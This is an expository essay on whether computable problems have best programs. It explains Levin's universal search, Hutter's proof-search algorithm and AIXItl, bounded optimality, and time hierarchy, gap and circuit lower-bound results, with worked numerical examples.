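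*Computational Complexity of Functions* (Levin 2014, translated from a 1974 Russian paper) gives a single description of both speedup and compression. For every computable function F, there is a computable function G that marks the boundary of the memory F needs. Suppose M is the memory use of any program at all. Then some program computes F with memory use M exactly when M is at least a fixed fraction of G. If we can choose a G that is itself the memory use of some program, F has a best program up to a constant factor. The compression theorem, which Levin credits to Michael Rabin, describes this case. If no such G exists, F has no such program.

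### Searching through all programs

The functions in the compression theorem are as artificial as Blum's. But Leonid Levin found a nearly best program for a large family of useful problems, those whose answers are easy to check. Sheffield (2023), in *the best algorithm ever*, uses factoring as an example. A program can check a proposed list of prime factors in polynomial time by multiplying them and testing whether each is prime, but finding the factors may take much longer.

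Levin's universal search runs all programs side by side on the input x and checks every output. A program of length l gets a 2^(−l) share of the time. We use a programming language in which no program's text is the beginning of another's, so the shares add up to at most 1. The search stops at the first output that passes the check. Programs that loop forever or give wrong answers use up only their own shares.

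If a program of l bits finds and checks an answer in t steps, universal search finds one in at most 2^l · t steps. For a 100-bit program, the factor 2^l is about 1.3 × 10³⁰. This factor does not depend on the input, so universal search is slower than the best program by at most a constant factor.

The search can share out the time by working in rounds. In round i, it runs each program of length l ≤ i for 2^(i − l) steps. Suppose a 20-bit program can factor a number in 1,000 steps. It first gets enough time in round 30, when it may run for 1,024 steps. That round takes at most 2³⁰ steps, and all the rounds so far take at most 2³¹, or about 2.1 billion.

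Levin stated the theorem without a proof in *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (1973). Lipton notes in *Levin's Great Discoveries* (2011) that the paper gave no hint of the method. In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* (2022), Levin recalls that Andrey Kolmogorov thought this kind of optimality too abstract but agreed that the paper could include it.

Writing down universal search for a problem doesn't require knowing how fast the problem can be solved. For example, the theorem implies that if any program can factor numbers in polynomial time, universal search does too.

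The result is also stronger than a guarantee for almost all inputs. Levin points out that one program for colouring graphs with three colours can't be beaten by more than a constant factor, even on an infinite subset of graphs. This problem therefore doesn't allow the large improvements on infinitely many inputs that are possible for regular expressions with squaring. The only strings that such an expression fails to match may be enormously long, so there is no quick way to check the answers.

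Universal search also needs an answer to exist. If a graph has no colouring with three colours, the search never stops unless we run an exhaustive search alongside it. For the same reason, universal search does not settle whether there is a nearly fastest program for recognising tautologies. A program can quickly check that given values make a formula false, but nobody knows an equally quick way to check that no such values exist.

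### How large must the constant be?

Computational Complexity's *Universal Search* (2003) describes a version that gives half the time to the first program on a list, a quarter to the second, an eighth to the third, and so on, so the factor for program number k is 2^k. Sheffield estimates that even a couple of lines of Python come after about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ other strings, which makes the factor 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Sharing time by program length instead reduces the factor to 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, for a program 1,000 bits long.

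In theory, even this difference is limited, and the simpler version is slower by at most a constant factor. In *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, Hutter (2002) observes that the version based on length is itself a program on the list. The simpler version therefore runs it with a fixed share of the time.

Levin measures the difficulty of finding a particular answer as the smallest value of l + log₂ t among programs that produce and check the answer, where l is the program's length in bits and t is the number of steps it takes. A 30-bit program that takes 2²⁰ steps and a 40-bit program that takes 2¹⁰ steps both give 50, and universal search needs about 2⁵⁰ steps in either case. With this measure, we can ask how hard it is to find a short proof of one theorem, such as Fermat's, rather than of theorems in general. But every unnecessary bit in a program doubles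 the search time, so the choice of programming language matters a great deal.

Levin asks whether every program for problems like three-colouring can be made ten times faster on some infinite set of inputs. He suspects that the constant factor need not be huge, because human brains evolved for jumping in trees and can still prove Fermat's theorem. He calls this only a feeling, and the evidence is weak, because people's success on some hard problems does not show that any one method comes close to the best program on all of them.

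Experience with earlier problems can reduce the constant. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (2004) describes experiments in which reusing earlier solutions made universal search 1,000 times faster, which is equivalent to shortening the required program by about ten bits. Li's 2026 article in *Entropy* describes the general method as dividing search effort according to a prior, a set of weights that favours some programs over others. It follows the method's use in planning and reinforcement learning, where a policy guides the search through a tree of possible actions.

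### Searching through proofs

Hutter's algorithm does not need to check answers. It looks instead for proofs that a program is correct and fast, which lets it handle any problem with a precise definition. The algorithm starts with a program for the problem, however slow, and runs three processes in parallel on the input x:

1. **Proof search, with 10% of the time.** This process goes through all proofs in a fixed formal system. Whenever a proof shows that some program p computes the same function as the original and takes at most t(x) steps on every x, it adds p and t to a list. Here t is also a program, which computes the time bound.
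2. **Evaluation of time bounds, with 10%.** This process computes t(x) for all the pairs on the list side by side. A pair with a total length of l bits gets the share 2^(−l). The process keeps track of the program with the smallest bound found so far.
3. **Execution, with 80%.** This process runs the program that currently has the smallest bound, first for 1 step, then for 2, 4, 8 and so on. It starts again each time, so it can switch to a better program. When a run finishes, the algorithm outputs the answer and stops.

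Hutter proved that for every program p with a provable time bound t, the algorithm takes at most

5 · t(x) + d · (time to compute t(x)) + c

steps, where d and c depend on p and t but not on x. Nobody needs to know p, t or the proofs in advance.

The factor of 5 comes from the execution process. Suppose it has settled on p, and t(x) is 1,000. The run limited to 1,024 steps will finish, and the runs up to and including it take at most 2,047 steps in total. In general, these runs take at most 4 · t(x) steps. Execution gets 80% of the time, so the whole algorithm takes at most 5 · t(x). If execution got 98%, the factor would fall to about 4.1, but d and c would be ten times as large.

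Hutter measures every program on the same universal machine, so a larger alphabet cannot reduce these numbers.

### The size of d and c

The constant d is 40 · 2^l, where l is the combined length of p and t. If l is 100 bits, d is about 5 × 10³¹. For a bound such as n³, d matters less and less as inputs grow, because computing n³ takes far fewer steps than running a program for n³ steps.

The constant c accounts for the time spent finding the proof. There are fewer than 2^(l+1) proofs of up to l bits, and checking one takes time proportional to l². The proof search gets only a tenth of the time, which multiplies the total by 10, and restarts in the execution process can multiply it by another 4. So c is 40 · 2^(l+1), multiplied by the time needed to check one proof.

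A proof of 1,000 bits is very short, about 125 characters of text. For a proof of that length, 40 · 2¹⁰⁰¹ is about 8.6 × 10³⁰², so c would be about 10³⁰³ steps even if checking a proof took only one step. If checking takes l² steps, which is a million here, c is about 10³⁰⁹. For a program that takes n² steps, the term 5 · t(x) reaches 10³⁰³ only when n is about 10¹⁵¹.

The algorithm can save its progress in the proof search, so c adds to its total running time only once, however many inputs it receives. Hutter also suggests replacing the brute-force search with a better theorem prover, which could reduce c.

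### One program for a whole series

For problems with provably correct programs, Hutter's algorithm can replace an endless series of improvements. Sheffield applies this to matrix multiplication. If a series of provably correct programs has exponents that approach some limit, Hutter's algorithm is at least as fast as each program up to constants, so its exponent is no larger than that limit. The exponents from Pass's explicit identities approach 9/4, so an algorithm that Hutter described in 2002 already achieves an exponent of 9/4.

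Hutter's algorithm is also short. The faster programs in Blum's theorem store more and more information, but starting Hutter's algorithm with the shortest program that provably computes a function adds only a fixed number of bits to that program. The result satisfies the same time bound, so it is both nearly the shortest and nearly the fastest of the programs that provably compute the function.

### Why this does not contradict Blum's theorem

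Hutter's guarantee covers only programs with a proof. Suppose we apply his algorithm to a function f with exponential speedup in time, and call the resulting program M. We assume the formal system proves only true statements, so M computes f.

The exact running time of a program is always a valid time bound, and we can compute it by running the program and counting its steps. For every program p that provably computes f, M therefore takes at most (5 + d) · cost(p, x) + c steps. If p were exponentially faster than M, we would have

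2^cost(p, x) < (5 + d) · cost(p, x) + c for almost all x.

This is impossible, because the left side is larger once cost(p, x) is large enough. Blum's theorem guarantees that some program for f is exponentially faster than M, but the formal system cannot prove that program correct. Adding true axioms may make M faster, but the same argument applies to the new system.

Sheffield attributes the missing proofs to the tables that the faster programs store, because no method can confirm in every case that a table is right.

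### What a proof requirement leaves out

Some programs for ordinary problems may also lack a proof. Computational Complexity points out that there could be a good factoring method that nobody can prove correct or fast. Hutter's algorithm would not use that method, but universal search would, because it checks the factors and needs no information about the program that found them.

If a program is provably correct but has no good time bound that is quick to compute, Hutter's algorithm can still use it, but the guaranteed factor is then 5 + d instead of 5. Hutter says the theorem does not help at all with problems that lack a precise definition.

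The formal system also cannot prove that Hutter's algorithm is correct, as van Emde Boas pointed out to Hutter. If the system contained a contradiction, it could prove that an incorrect program is correct, and the algorithm might run that program. A proof that the algorithm is correct would therefore show that the system is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

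Sheffield asks whether matrix multiplication could have an endless series of better programs that nobody can prove correct. A random test rules this out if programs may use random numbers. To check whether C is the product of A and B, we choose a random list v of zeros and ones and compare C·v with A·(B·v). This takes time proportional to n², because it never multiplies two matrices. If C is wrong, each test detects the error at least half the time, so twenty tests all miss it less than once in a million.

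Universal search can use this test to check the outputs of all programs, repeating it more often for programs further down the list to keep the total chance of error small. This gives a randomised program that no other program for matrix multiplication beats by more than a constant factor. So if we allow random numbers and a small chance of error, improvements by ever smaller logarithmic factors cannot continue forever.

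### Nearly optimal programs under a step budget

A computer that takes 10¹⁸ steps per second takes about 3.2 × 10²⁵ steps in a year. In that year, universal search can give a 60-bit program about 27 million steps and an 80-bit program about 26. A program of 85 bits or more gets less than one step. Ten characters of ordinary text take up 80 bits, and a typical merge sort program is much longer than that. Universal search would therefore not start running it within the year, although the program could sort a billion items with about 30 billion comparisons.

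Hutter's algorithm would do little better. If checking a proof of l bits takes l² steps, a tenth of the allowed steps is enough to check all proofs of up to 68 bits, or about eight characters. Unless one of these proofs is useful, the algorithm runs the program it started with, up to five times more slowly.

Optimality up to a constant factor concerns inputs that grow without limit. If inputs have a maximum length, every program that always halts is optimal in this sense, because its running time is at most some finite multiple of the best. For lists of up to a million items, insertion sort's worst case is at most about 25,000 times merge sort's bound of N lg N. Insertion sort is therefore optimal up to a constant factor on these lists, with a far smaller constant than universal search has for a 100-bit program. Yet, as the earlier example showed, merge sort can sort much longer lists with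 the same number of comparisons.

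## Is there a best program when the budget and the input are finite?

Blum's theorem needs infinitely many inputs, because each faster program may be slow on finitely many of them. If we fix the machine, a step budget T and a finite set of inputs, then for any score we use to compare programs, some program is at least as good as every other.

### Why a best program exists

Step counts are whole numbers, so a series of ever faster programs must end on any finite set of inputs, as it does on a single input, if we compare total running times. If a program takes at most a million steps on each of 1,000 inputs, its total is at most a billion. Each better program lowers the total by at least one step, so there can be at most a billion improvements.

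The program with the lowest total may not be the fastest on every input, as we saw with insertion sort and merge sort. So we have to choose a score before we can ask which program is best.

The score can also measure something other than speed. Suppose the machine writes at most one bit per step. Within T steps, it can output any string of up to T bits or fail to finish, which makes 2^(T+1) possible results for each input. For T = 10 and four inputs, there are 2,048 results per input and 2,048⁴ combinations, or about 1.8 × 10¹³. Every program produces one of these combinations, and each combination has a score, so the infinitely many programs have only finitely many scores. One of those scores must be the highest, even if no program can compute the score.

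There is therefore a best result that any program could achieve within T steps, including programs that nobody will ever find.

For a function f with exponential speedup, the program that computes f on the inputs from 1 to N in the fewest total steps keeps changing as N grows. If one program p were best for every large N, it would compute f on all inputs, and Blum's theorem would provide a faster program q. Even if q took a million more steps than p on early inputs, it would save at least one step on almost every later input, so its total would eventually be lower.

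### A lookup table for every question

We can know that a best program exists without knowing how good it is. For yes-or-no questions about 30 bits, it can be perfect even with a very small step budget.

A budget of 31 steps is enough to compute any yes-or-no function of 30 bits, because a program can store the answer for every input. There are 2³⁰ inputs, or about 1.07 billion, and the program keeps their answers at the ends of a binary tree. It goes left for each 0 in the input and right for each 1, reaches the correct answer after 30 steps, and outputs it in one more. One of these functions gives the answer to whether each 30-bit program halts. The tree for that function exists, although no general method could fill in such trees for programs of every length.

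With one bit per answer, the table for 30-bit questions takes up about 134 megabytes, which would fit on a phone. For 60-bit questions, the number of steps only rises to 61, but the table takes up about 144,000 terabytes. The step budget also doesn't count the work of filling in the table. If a computer needs one second to find each answer, filling in the 30-bit table takes 34 years.

How fast a lookup table runs depends on how the machine stores it. *The Information-theoretic and Algorithmic Approach to Human, Animal and Artificial Cognition* (2015) gives the running time of a lookup table as constant, which assumes that the machine can fetch any entry equally fast. If a fixed machine keeps the program text on an ordinary tape, its head cannot reach most of a table with a billion entries in a million steps, so a step budget also limits how much of a program's text the machine can use. This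 limit is far weaker with tree storage or random access.

Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) applies the lookup table to the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by exchanging messages. Aaronson assumes that two people exchange at most 10²⁰ bits before one is convinced that the other is conscious. A table could then list every possible conversation up to that length, with the person's next reply. The table would be far too large to fit in the observed universe, but it would be finite, so some program gives the same replies as the person. Aaronson concludes that anyone who believes computers cannot pass the test has to argue from the resources they would need, because computability alone does not rule out passing.

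### Limiting the length of programs

To exclude large tables, we can also limit program length to L bits. There are fewer than 2^(L+1) programs of up to L bits, and each computes at most one function. But there are 2^(2³⁰) yes-or-no functions of 30 bits, because the answer for each of the 2³⁰ inputs can be "yes" or "no". This number has about 323 million digits.

If L is one million, the programs can compute at most 2^1,000,001 of the 2^1,073,741,824 functions. Even if L is only 21 bits less than the number of entries in the table, fewer than one function in a million has a short enough program. This count includes every program, however long it runs, so a larger step budget cannot help with the remaining functions.

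Claude Shannon used a similar argument for circuits. A circuit's size limits both the length of its description and the amount of computing it does, because it contains and uses each gate only once. *Bounds on the realizations of zero-nonzero patterns and sign conditions of polynomials* (2024) states that almost all yes-or-no functions of n bits need on the order of 2ⁿ/n gates, and that a circuit of that order is always enough. For n = 30, 2ⁿ/n is about 36 million. *On the Incompressibility of Truth With Application to Circuit Complexity* (2025) states that circuits of this size achieve almost no compression, since describing one takes about as many bits as the function's table of outputs.

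Counting shows that most functions have no short program, but it doesn't identify which ones. Many functions that people care about do have short programs. For example, a short program can test whether a 30-bit number is prime by trying to divide it by every number from 2 to 32,767. That may take tens of thousands of divisions, while the lookup table takes 31 steps but has a billion entries.

There are also intermediate cases. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) describes a search for the only n-bit string that passes a test. The search is given the first few bits and tries every possible ending. For n = 30, it may need about a billion tests if given no bits, about a million if given ten, and one if given all thirty. Each extra bit halves the maximum number of tests in this search, although a different method might be faster.

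### Trying every program

When both the number of steps and the program's length are limited, we can find the best program by trying every one. We run each program of up to L bits on every input, stop it after T steps, and keep the program with the highest score. The method works for any score that we can compute from the results.

For each input, the search takes T · 2^L steps, up to a small constant factor. If T is a million and L is 60, it runs about 2⁶¹ programs and takes about 2.3 × 10²⁴ steps. A computer that takes 10¹⁸ steps per second would need 27 days. For L = 100, it would need about 80 billion years.

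The search program can be very short, because it only has to contain T, L and the scoring rule. But it takes far more than T steps, so it exceeds the budget. If we know all the inputs in advance, we can run the search once and then use only the program it finds, which stays within T steps.

This is what one simple method requires, and better methods may exist. Still, even if an efficient program exists, there may be no efficient way to find it. Aaronson credits Gil Kalai with suggesting that an efficient program could pass the Turing test even if finding such a program took exponential resources.

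Sunehag describes a version of the search that needs no fixed step budget. It uses a finite set of training tasks whose answers can be checked. Each candidate program runs in alternation with a slow, exhaustive method that eventually solves every task, so each trial ends even if the candidate never halts. The search keeps the candidate with the lowest total number of steps, including the steps spent checking answers. One candidate is an empty program, which leaves all the work to the exhaustive method, so the winner can't be worse than that method on the training tasks.

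A penalty for length can also replace the limit L. Suppose the exhaustive method takes 10,000 steps in total and each bit of a candidate counts as ten extra steps. No candidate longer than 1,000 bits can beat that total, so the search has to try only finitely many candidates.

Sunehag notes that reducing work on the training tasks does not guarantee less work on other tasks. If the length limit is high enough, the winning program could be a table of the training answers.

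### AIXItl

Hutter used a search through all short programs to design AIXItl, a bounded version of an idealised agent called AIXI. AIXI chooses actions to maximise its expected reward across every environment that a program can simulate, giving more weight to environments with shorter programs.

No program can carry out AIXI's calculation. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* that no program can even produce a series of guesses that always settles on AIXI's next action. One reason is that two actions may have exactly the same value, so a program can keep improving its estimates without ever determining which action to choose.

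AIXItl limits the programs it considers to l bits and to t steps per cycle, where a cycle consists of one action and the observation that follows. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of its expected future reward. A program could be chosen every time by inflating its estimate, so AIXItl accepts only programs with a proof, of at most a fixed length, that their estimates are never too high. Like Hutter's algorithm for single problems, it therefore depends on a search through proofs.

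Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007) gives the construction:

1. Before the first cycle, go through all possible proofs up to the length limit. Keep every program of at most l bits that has a valid proof.
2. In each cycle, run all these programs on the history so far, for at most t steps each. If a program does not finish in time, treat its claimed reward as zero.
3. Take the action proposed by the program with the highest claim, observe the result, and begin the next cycle.

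For example, if three programs output reward estimates of 5, 7 and 3, AIXItl takes the second program's action. It may take a different program's action in the next cycle.

Hutter proved that AIXItl is at least as good as every program within the limits, in the sense that it claims at least as high a reward after every possible history. But a program's claim may be far below the reward it would obtain. A program that acts very well but cannot justify a high claim within t steps can therefore lose to a worse program that can. Hutter also warns that a program may be unable to continue a strategy that another program began, as a chess player may struggle to take over someone else's game.

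The expected reward also depends on the weights given to the possible environments. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a "dogmatic" choice of weights introduced by Leike and Hutter. An agent with these weights expects no further reward if it ever departs from some arbitrary policy. AIXI with such weights may never learn to act well, even with unlimited computation.

AIXItl takes about 2^l · t steps per cycle. With l = 60 and t = 1,000,000, a computer running 10¹⁸ steps per second would need about 13 days for each action. As in Hutter's algorithm for single problems, the search through proofs takes far longer. For proofs of 1,000 bits, it takes about 10³⁰⁷ steps before the first action. By its own measure, AIXItl is at least as good as any program within the limits, but it far exceeds the time limit itself.

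Hutter would have preferred an agent that takes at most t steps per cycle and is at least as good as every other agent within that limit. He suspected that no such agent exists. His suspicion doesn't contradict the earlier argument, because he compares agents on many scores, one for each possible history. Suppose program A's claimed rewards in two situations are 5 and 3, and program B's are 2 and 7. B has the higher average, but each program is better than the other in one situation. A program that ran both and followed the one with the higher claimed reward would be at least as good as either in both situations, but it might need more than t steps.

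The value of being the best program also depends on how good the competing programs are. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), Hutter considered a simpler agent that averages over environments with limited length l and limited computation time. In chess, this agent takes 2^l · t steps to outperform every player that searches the game tree by brute force in t steps. Hutter considered this result useless in practice because those brute-force players are very poor.

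*Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) proposes agents without fixed limits on time or program length. Their models are written in languages whose programs always halt, such as typed lambda calculi. This keeps the agents computable and covers more environments, but the set of programs is no longer finite, so it can't be searched exhaustively.

### Bounded optimality

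*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) defines rationality in terms of the best program for a given machine. In the classical definition, a rational agent always chooses the action with the highest expected utility, where utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is. But finding that action takes time. A chess program that searches the whole game tree would choose the right move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose on time.

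Russell and Subramanian therefore compare programs instead of actions. They fix a machine M, a set of environments with a probability for each, and a utility for each possible course of events. The value V of a program is its average utility when it runs on M, including any losses caused by slow computation. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program for M has a higher value.

Russell and Subramanian give the example of a computer with eight megabytes of memory that plays chess under tournament rules. Eight megabytes are 2²⁶ bits, so the memory can hold any one of 2^(2²⁶) programs, a number with about 20 million digits. At least one of these programs has the highest expected score against a given group of opponents. This is another finite case, because the memory limits the program's length and the chess clock limits its steps. Russell and Subramanian did not know which program was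 best.

It is possible to find the best program for a simple machine that sorts mail. Its program is a sequence of procedures for reading an address, each with a known running time and quality. When the next letter arrives, the machine uses the result of the highest-quality procedure it has completed. If the deadline is known, the best program runs only the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time.

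Choosing a program is harder when the deadline is uncertain. Russell and Subramanian consider three procedures, with qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and running times of 2, 5 and 7 seconds. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first ten seconds. If the machine runs the procedures in this order, they finish after 2, 7 and 14 seconds. The deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds half the time, and between 7 and 10 seconds 30% of the time, so the expected quality is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. Running only the second procedure also gives 0.25, while running only the third gives 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. No other order does better than 0.25, so this machine has several best programs.

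In a simulation with 40 neural networks of different speeds, the best sequence achieved about 7% more utility than the best single network, with no extra computing resources, when a letter arrived every ten seconds on average. For some types of uncertain deadline, the time to find the best sequence grows only with the square of the number of procedures. This is possible because the search covers only sequences of given procedures, not every program that fits in the machine's memory.

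The qualities can also be learned from experience. If each learned procedure is within 0.01 of the best one with the same running time, and each quality estimate is within 0.01 of the true quality, the resulting program is within 0.03 of the best value. Russell and Subramanian's theorem gives this guarantee with high probability.

### When the environments grow

Russell and Subramanian thought that strict bounded optimality might be too demanding for general results, so they also defined an asymptotic version. A program is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there is a constant k such that, on a machine k times as fast, its worst-case value is at least as high as that of any other program on the original machine. This has to hold for all environments above some level of complexity.

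This version allows one program to handle unknown deadlines. The program runs the best procedure for a one-second deadline, then the best for two seconds, four, eight and so on, and keeps the latest result. If the deadline comes after 100 seconds, it has finished the procedures for up to 32 seconds, which take 63 seconds in total. In general, the last completed procedure had at least about a quarter of the available time, so a machine four times as fast makes up for the loss.

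Russell and Subramanian also proved that, for ordinary computational problems, a program is asymptotically bounded-optimal exactly when its worst-case running time is within a constant factor of the best. A function with exponential speedup therefore has no asymptotically bounded-optimal program, although it has a best program for every finite set of inputs.

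## What can no program do within the budget?

To show that no program can do a task within the budget, we need a proof that covers every possible program, including ones nobody will ever write. Knowing that some program is the best within the budget does not tell us what that program fails to do. Such proofs are easy for tasks with a lot of input or output and for problems constructed to be hard, but very difficult for most of the problems people want to solve.

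### Reading, writing and sorting

The head on a Turing machine's input tape reads one square per step, so in T steps a program reads at most T symbols of its input. Suppose a program must check whether a string of two million bits contains a 1, and it stops after a million steps. On a string of zeros, it leaves at least a million bits unread. If we change one of the unread bits to a 1, the program takes the same steps and gives the same answer, so it is wrong about one of the two strings.

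In T steps, a program can write at most T symbols on its output tape. In binary, the number 2^(2ⁿ) is a 1 followed by 2ⁿ zeros. For n = 40, writing it out takes at least about 1.1 trillion steps, even though the input is only six bits long. These bounds count symbols, so they depend on the alphabet. A machine that can print up to k digits on one square, as Hartmanis and Stearns allow, can print kT digits in T steps.

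Hartmanis and Hopcroft extend the bound on output size to every complexity measure. For each measure, there is a computable function h such that if a program has complexity c on input n, its output is smaller than h(n, c), for almost all n. Functions that grow extremely fast therefore have extremely high complexity. The converse fails, because a function can have arbitrarily high complexity even if its only values are "yes" and "no".

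We can find a minimum number of comparisons for sorting by counting the possible orders. A list of N different items can be in any of N! orders, where N! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to N. Each comparison has two outcomes, so c comparisons can distinguish at most 2ᶜ orders. Four items have 24 possible orders and four comparisons can distinguish at most 16, so sorting four items takes at least five comparisons in the worst case.

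For large N, this lower bound, lg N!, is about N lg N − 1.44N. Sorting a million items therefore takes at least 18.5 million comparisons, and merge sort needs at most 19.9 million. With a budget of one million comparisons, no program is guaranteed to sort more than about 68,400 items. Merge sort is guaranteed to sort about 62,700, which is close to that limit.

This limit covers only programs that learn about the items by comparing them. If all the items are whole numbers from 1 to 100, a program can count how often each number occurs and write the list out in order without comparing any two items.

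### More steps, more problems

For every computable time limit T, Hartmanis and Stearns found a computable sequence of binary digits that no machine can print within the limit. They show that a program can list all the sequences that machines can print in time. The program runs each machine and, if the machine is ever late with a digit, prints zeros from then on. They then choose a sequence whose i-th digit differs from the i-th digit of the i-th sequence on the list. If the list begins with 0110…, 1010… and 0011…, the new sequence begins with 110. The new sequence differs from every sequence on the list, so no machine can print it within the limit.

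Mathematicians call this method diagonalisation. Here it shows that a large enough increase in the limit always allows something new, but not how large the increase must be. The time hierarchy theorem gives an answer for Turing machines with several tapes. It applies to two step budgets, f(n) and g(n), that are easy to compute and allow at least enough time to read the input. If g(n) grows faster than f(n) · log f(n), there is a yes-or-no problem that some program can solve within g(n) steps but no program can solve within f(n) steps.

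The proof uses a program D that works much like diag in Jones's proof, but takes inputs of the form p#w, where p is the text of a program and w is any string. The string w only makes the input longer. On an input of length n, D computes g(n), starts a clock on a separate tape, and simulates p on the whole input p#w until p answers or the clock reaches g(n). D then contradicts p as diag does.

D takes at most a fixed multiple of g(n) steps, which linear speedup can reduce to g(n). Suppose that p gives the same answers as D and never takes more than f(n) steps. Simulating p takes at most C · f(n) · log f(n) steps, where C depends on p but not on w. If w is long enough, this is less than g(n), so the simulation finishes and D gives the opposite answer to p, which is a contradiction.

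For example, suppose f(n) is n², g(n) is n³, and C is 1,000. The simulation takes at most 1,000 · n² · 2 lg n steps, which is less than n³ once the input is about 30,000 symbols long. A larger alphabet would make p faster but would also increase C, and a longer w would offset the increase.

The logarithm arises because a machine with a fixed number of tapes needs extra steps to simulate one with many tapes. In Jones's language, simulation multiplies the number of steps by only a constant, so raising the budget by a constant factor is enough to solve problems that no program could solve within the original budget.

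The hierarchy theorem does not conflict with Blum's theorem, because it compares budgets, while Blum's compares programs for a single function. Every computable budget excludes some computable functions, but a function need not have a smallest budget that includes it. For example, no cap in the sequence h(n − k) is the smallest that is enough for Hartmanis and Hopcroft's function f. Because f has no best program, Hartmanis and Hopcroft classify functions by the budgets that are enough for them.

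### A finite version

Diagonalisation also works when the number of steps and the length of programs are both fixed. We run each program p of at most L bits on its own text for T steps. If p answers "yes" in that time, we define the correct answer for p as "no"; otherwise, it is "yes". The task is to give the correct answer for every such p, which requires predicting whether p will answer "yes" within T steps.

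Suppose a program q of at most L bits could do this within T steps each time. One of its inputs is its own text, and the correct answer for that input is the opposite of the yes or no that q gives. So no program of at most L bits can do the task within T steps on all these inputs.

This argument describes a specific function that no short program can compute in time, whereas counting programs shows that most functions have no short program without identifying such a function. A longer program may be able to compute the function in time. For L = 30, there are about 2.1 billion inputs, and a lookup table of all the answers takes about 268 megabytes. A program that stores the table as a tree needs only about 31 steps to look up an answer. This program is much longer than 30 bits, so its own text is not one of the inputs.

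A short program can also do the task if it is allowed more than T steps. It simulates p for T steps and reverses the answer. If this program fits within L bits, the argument shows that it must take more than T steps when run on its own text.

The bound guarantees only that q is wrong about a very small fraction of inputs. In a language that ignores any text after the end of a program, every text that begins with q behaves as q does, so q is wrong about all of them. If q is 1,000 bits long and L is much larger, these texts make up about one in 10³⁰¹ inputs. The argument does not settle whether q can be right about all the others.

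### Budgets where more steps add nothing

A much larger budget does not always allow programs to compute more functions. This follows from the gap theorem, which Boris Trakhtenbrot and Allan Borodin proved independently. For every computable function r with r(y) ≥ y, there is an increasing, computable budget t such that raising the cap from t(n) to r(t(n)) adds no new function. A program only has to stay within the cap for almost all inputs n, which we again treat as numbers.

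Let r(y) = 2ʸ. To choose t(n), we look only at programs 1 to n in a list of all programs. We want a number y such that none of them halts on input n in more than y but at most 2ʸ steps. We start with some y above t(n − 1) and consider the range from y to 2ʸ, then the range from 2ʸ to 2^(2ʸ), and so on. Each program halts on input n at most once, so the halting times of the n programs fall in at most n of these ranges. At least one of the first n + 1 ranges is therefore empty, and we let t(n) be the start of the first empty range.

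Suppose n is 3 and we start at 2. The ranges are 2 to 4, 4 to 16, 16 to 65,536, and 65,536 to 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, a number with 19,729 digits. If the three programs halt after 3, 10 and 500 steps, one halts in each of the first three ranges, so t(3) is 65,536, the start of the fourth. If the third program never halts, t(3) is 16. In either case, we can find t(3) by running each program for a limited number of steps, so t is computable.

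Suppose that program i takes at most 2^t(n) steps for almost all n. By construction, for every n ≥ i, program i does not halt on input n after more than t(n) and at most 2^t(n) steps. It therefore takes at most t(n) steps for almost all n, so raising the cap from t(n) to 2^t(n) admits no additional programs.

Hartmanis and Hopcroft conclude that, no matter how much faster a new computer is than an old one or how many more instructions it has, there are infinitely many computable budgets within which both computers can compute exactly the same functions.

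Ordinary budgets such as n² have no gap of this kind, because they are easy to compute. The program D in the hierarchy theorem must compute its time limit before it can use it as a clock. With a gap budget, this takes too long. A program that computes t(n) and then counts from 1 to t(n) takes more than t(n) steps. For large enough n, its running time cannot fall in the gap, so it must take more than 2^t(n) steps. Enforcing the cap t(n) in this way would therefore take more steps than even the raised cap allows.

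A constant cap has no gap either. A program limited to a million steps cannot check whether symbol number 1,000,001 of its input is a 1, but it can with a few more steps.

Hartmanis and Hopcroft also describe the naming theorem, which partly makes up for the gaps. Different budgets can allow the same set of functions. The theorem provides a collection of budgets that covers every such set and has no arbitrarily large gaps above its members, though there may be some below them. For budgets in general, Hartmanis and Stearns proved that no procedure can always decide whether two computable time limits allow machines to print the same sequences.

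### Lower bounds for useful problems

The problem in the hierarchy theorem is constructed only to contradict programs. Some useful problems also have strong lower bounds, including problems about regular expressions with squaring, which can describe the computations of other programs. Researchers have proved much weaker lower bounds for problems in NP, whose "yes" answers are easy to check.

One approach uses circuits. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) notes that circuits with about T log T gates can simulate T steps of a multitape Turing machine. A problem that needs large circuits therefore needs many steps, and if some problem in NP needed circuits of more than polynomial size, P and NP would be different. But nobody has proved even that some problem in NP needs circuits whose size grows faster than linearly with the input length.

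3-SAT, a central problem in NP, is to decide whether some choice of truth values makes a formula true, where the formula is a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c" that must all hold. In November, *A (17/7-o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (2026) gave a lower bound of about 2.43n gates for formulas of n bits, or about 2.4 million gates for a formula of a million bits. Because simulating T steps may take T log T gates, a gate bound proportional to n implies a weaker lower bound on running time than the one we already have because a program must read its input.

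Researchers have also proved that certain other explicitly defined functions of n bits need at least about 3.1n gates, or about 3,100 when n = 1,000. Shannon's counting argument shows that almost all functions of 1,000 bits need about 10²⁹⁸ gates.

Because proofs are so rare, researchers have derived many lower bounds from unproved hypotheses. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the exponential-time hypothesis, which is that for some constant c > 0, every program for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps, where n is now the number of variables. It implies lower bounds for many other problems, including finding a large clique, a group of points in a network that are all directly linked to each other.

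In October 2026, OpenAI proved that the hypothesis is false. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), its algorithm takes about 2ᴱ steps, where E is at most a constant times

n · log log n / √(log n).

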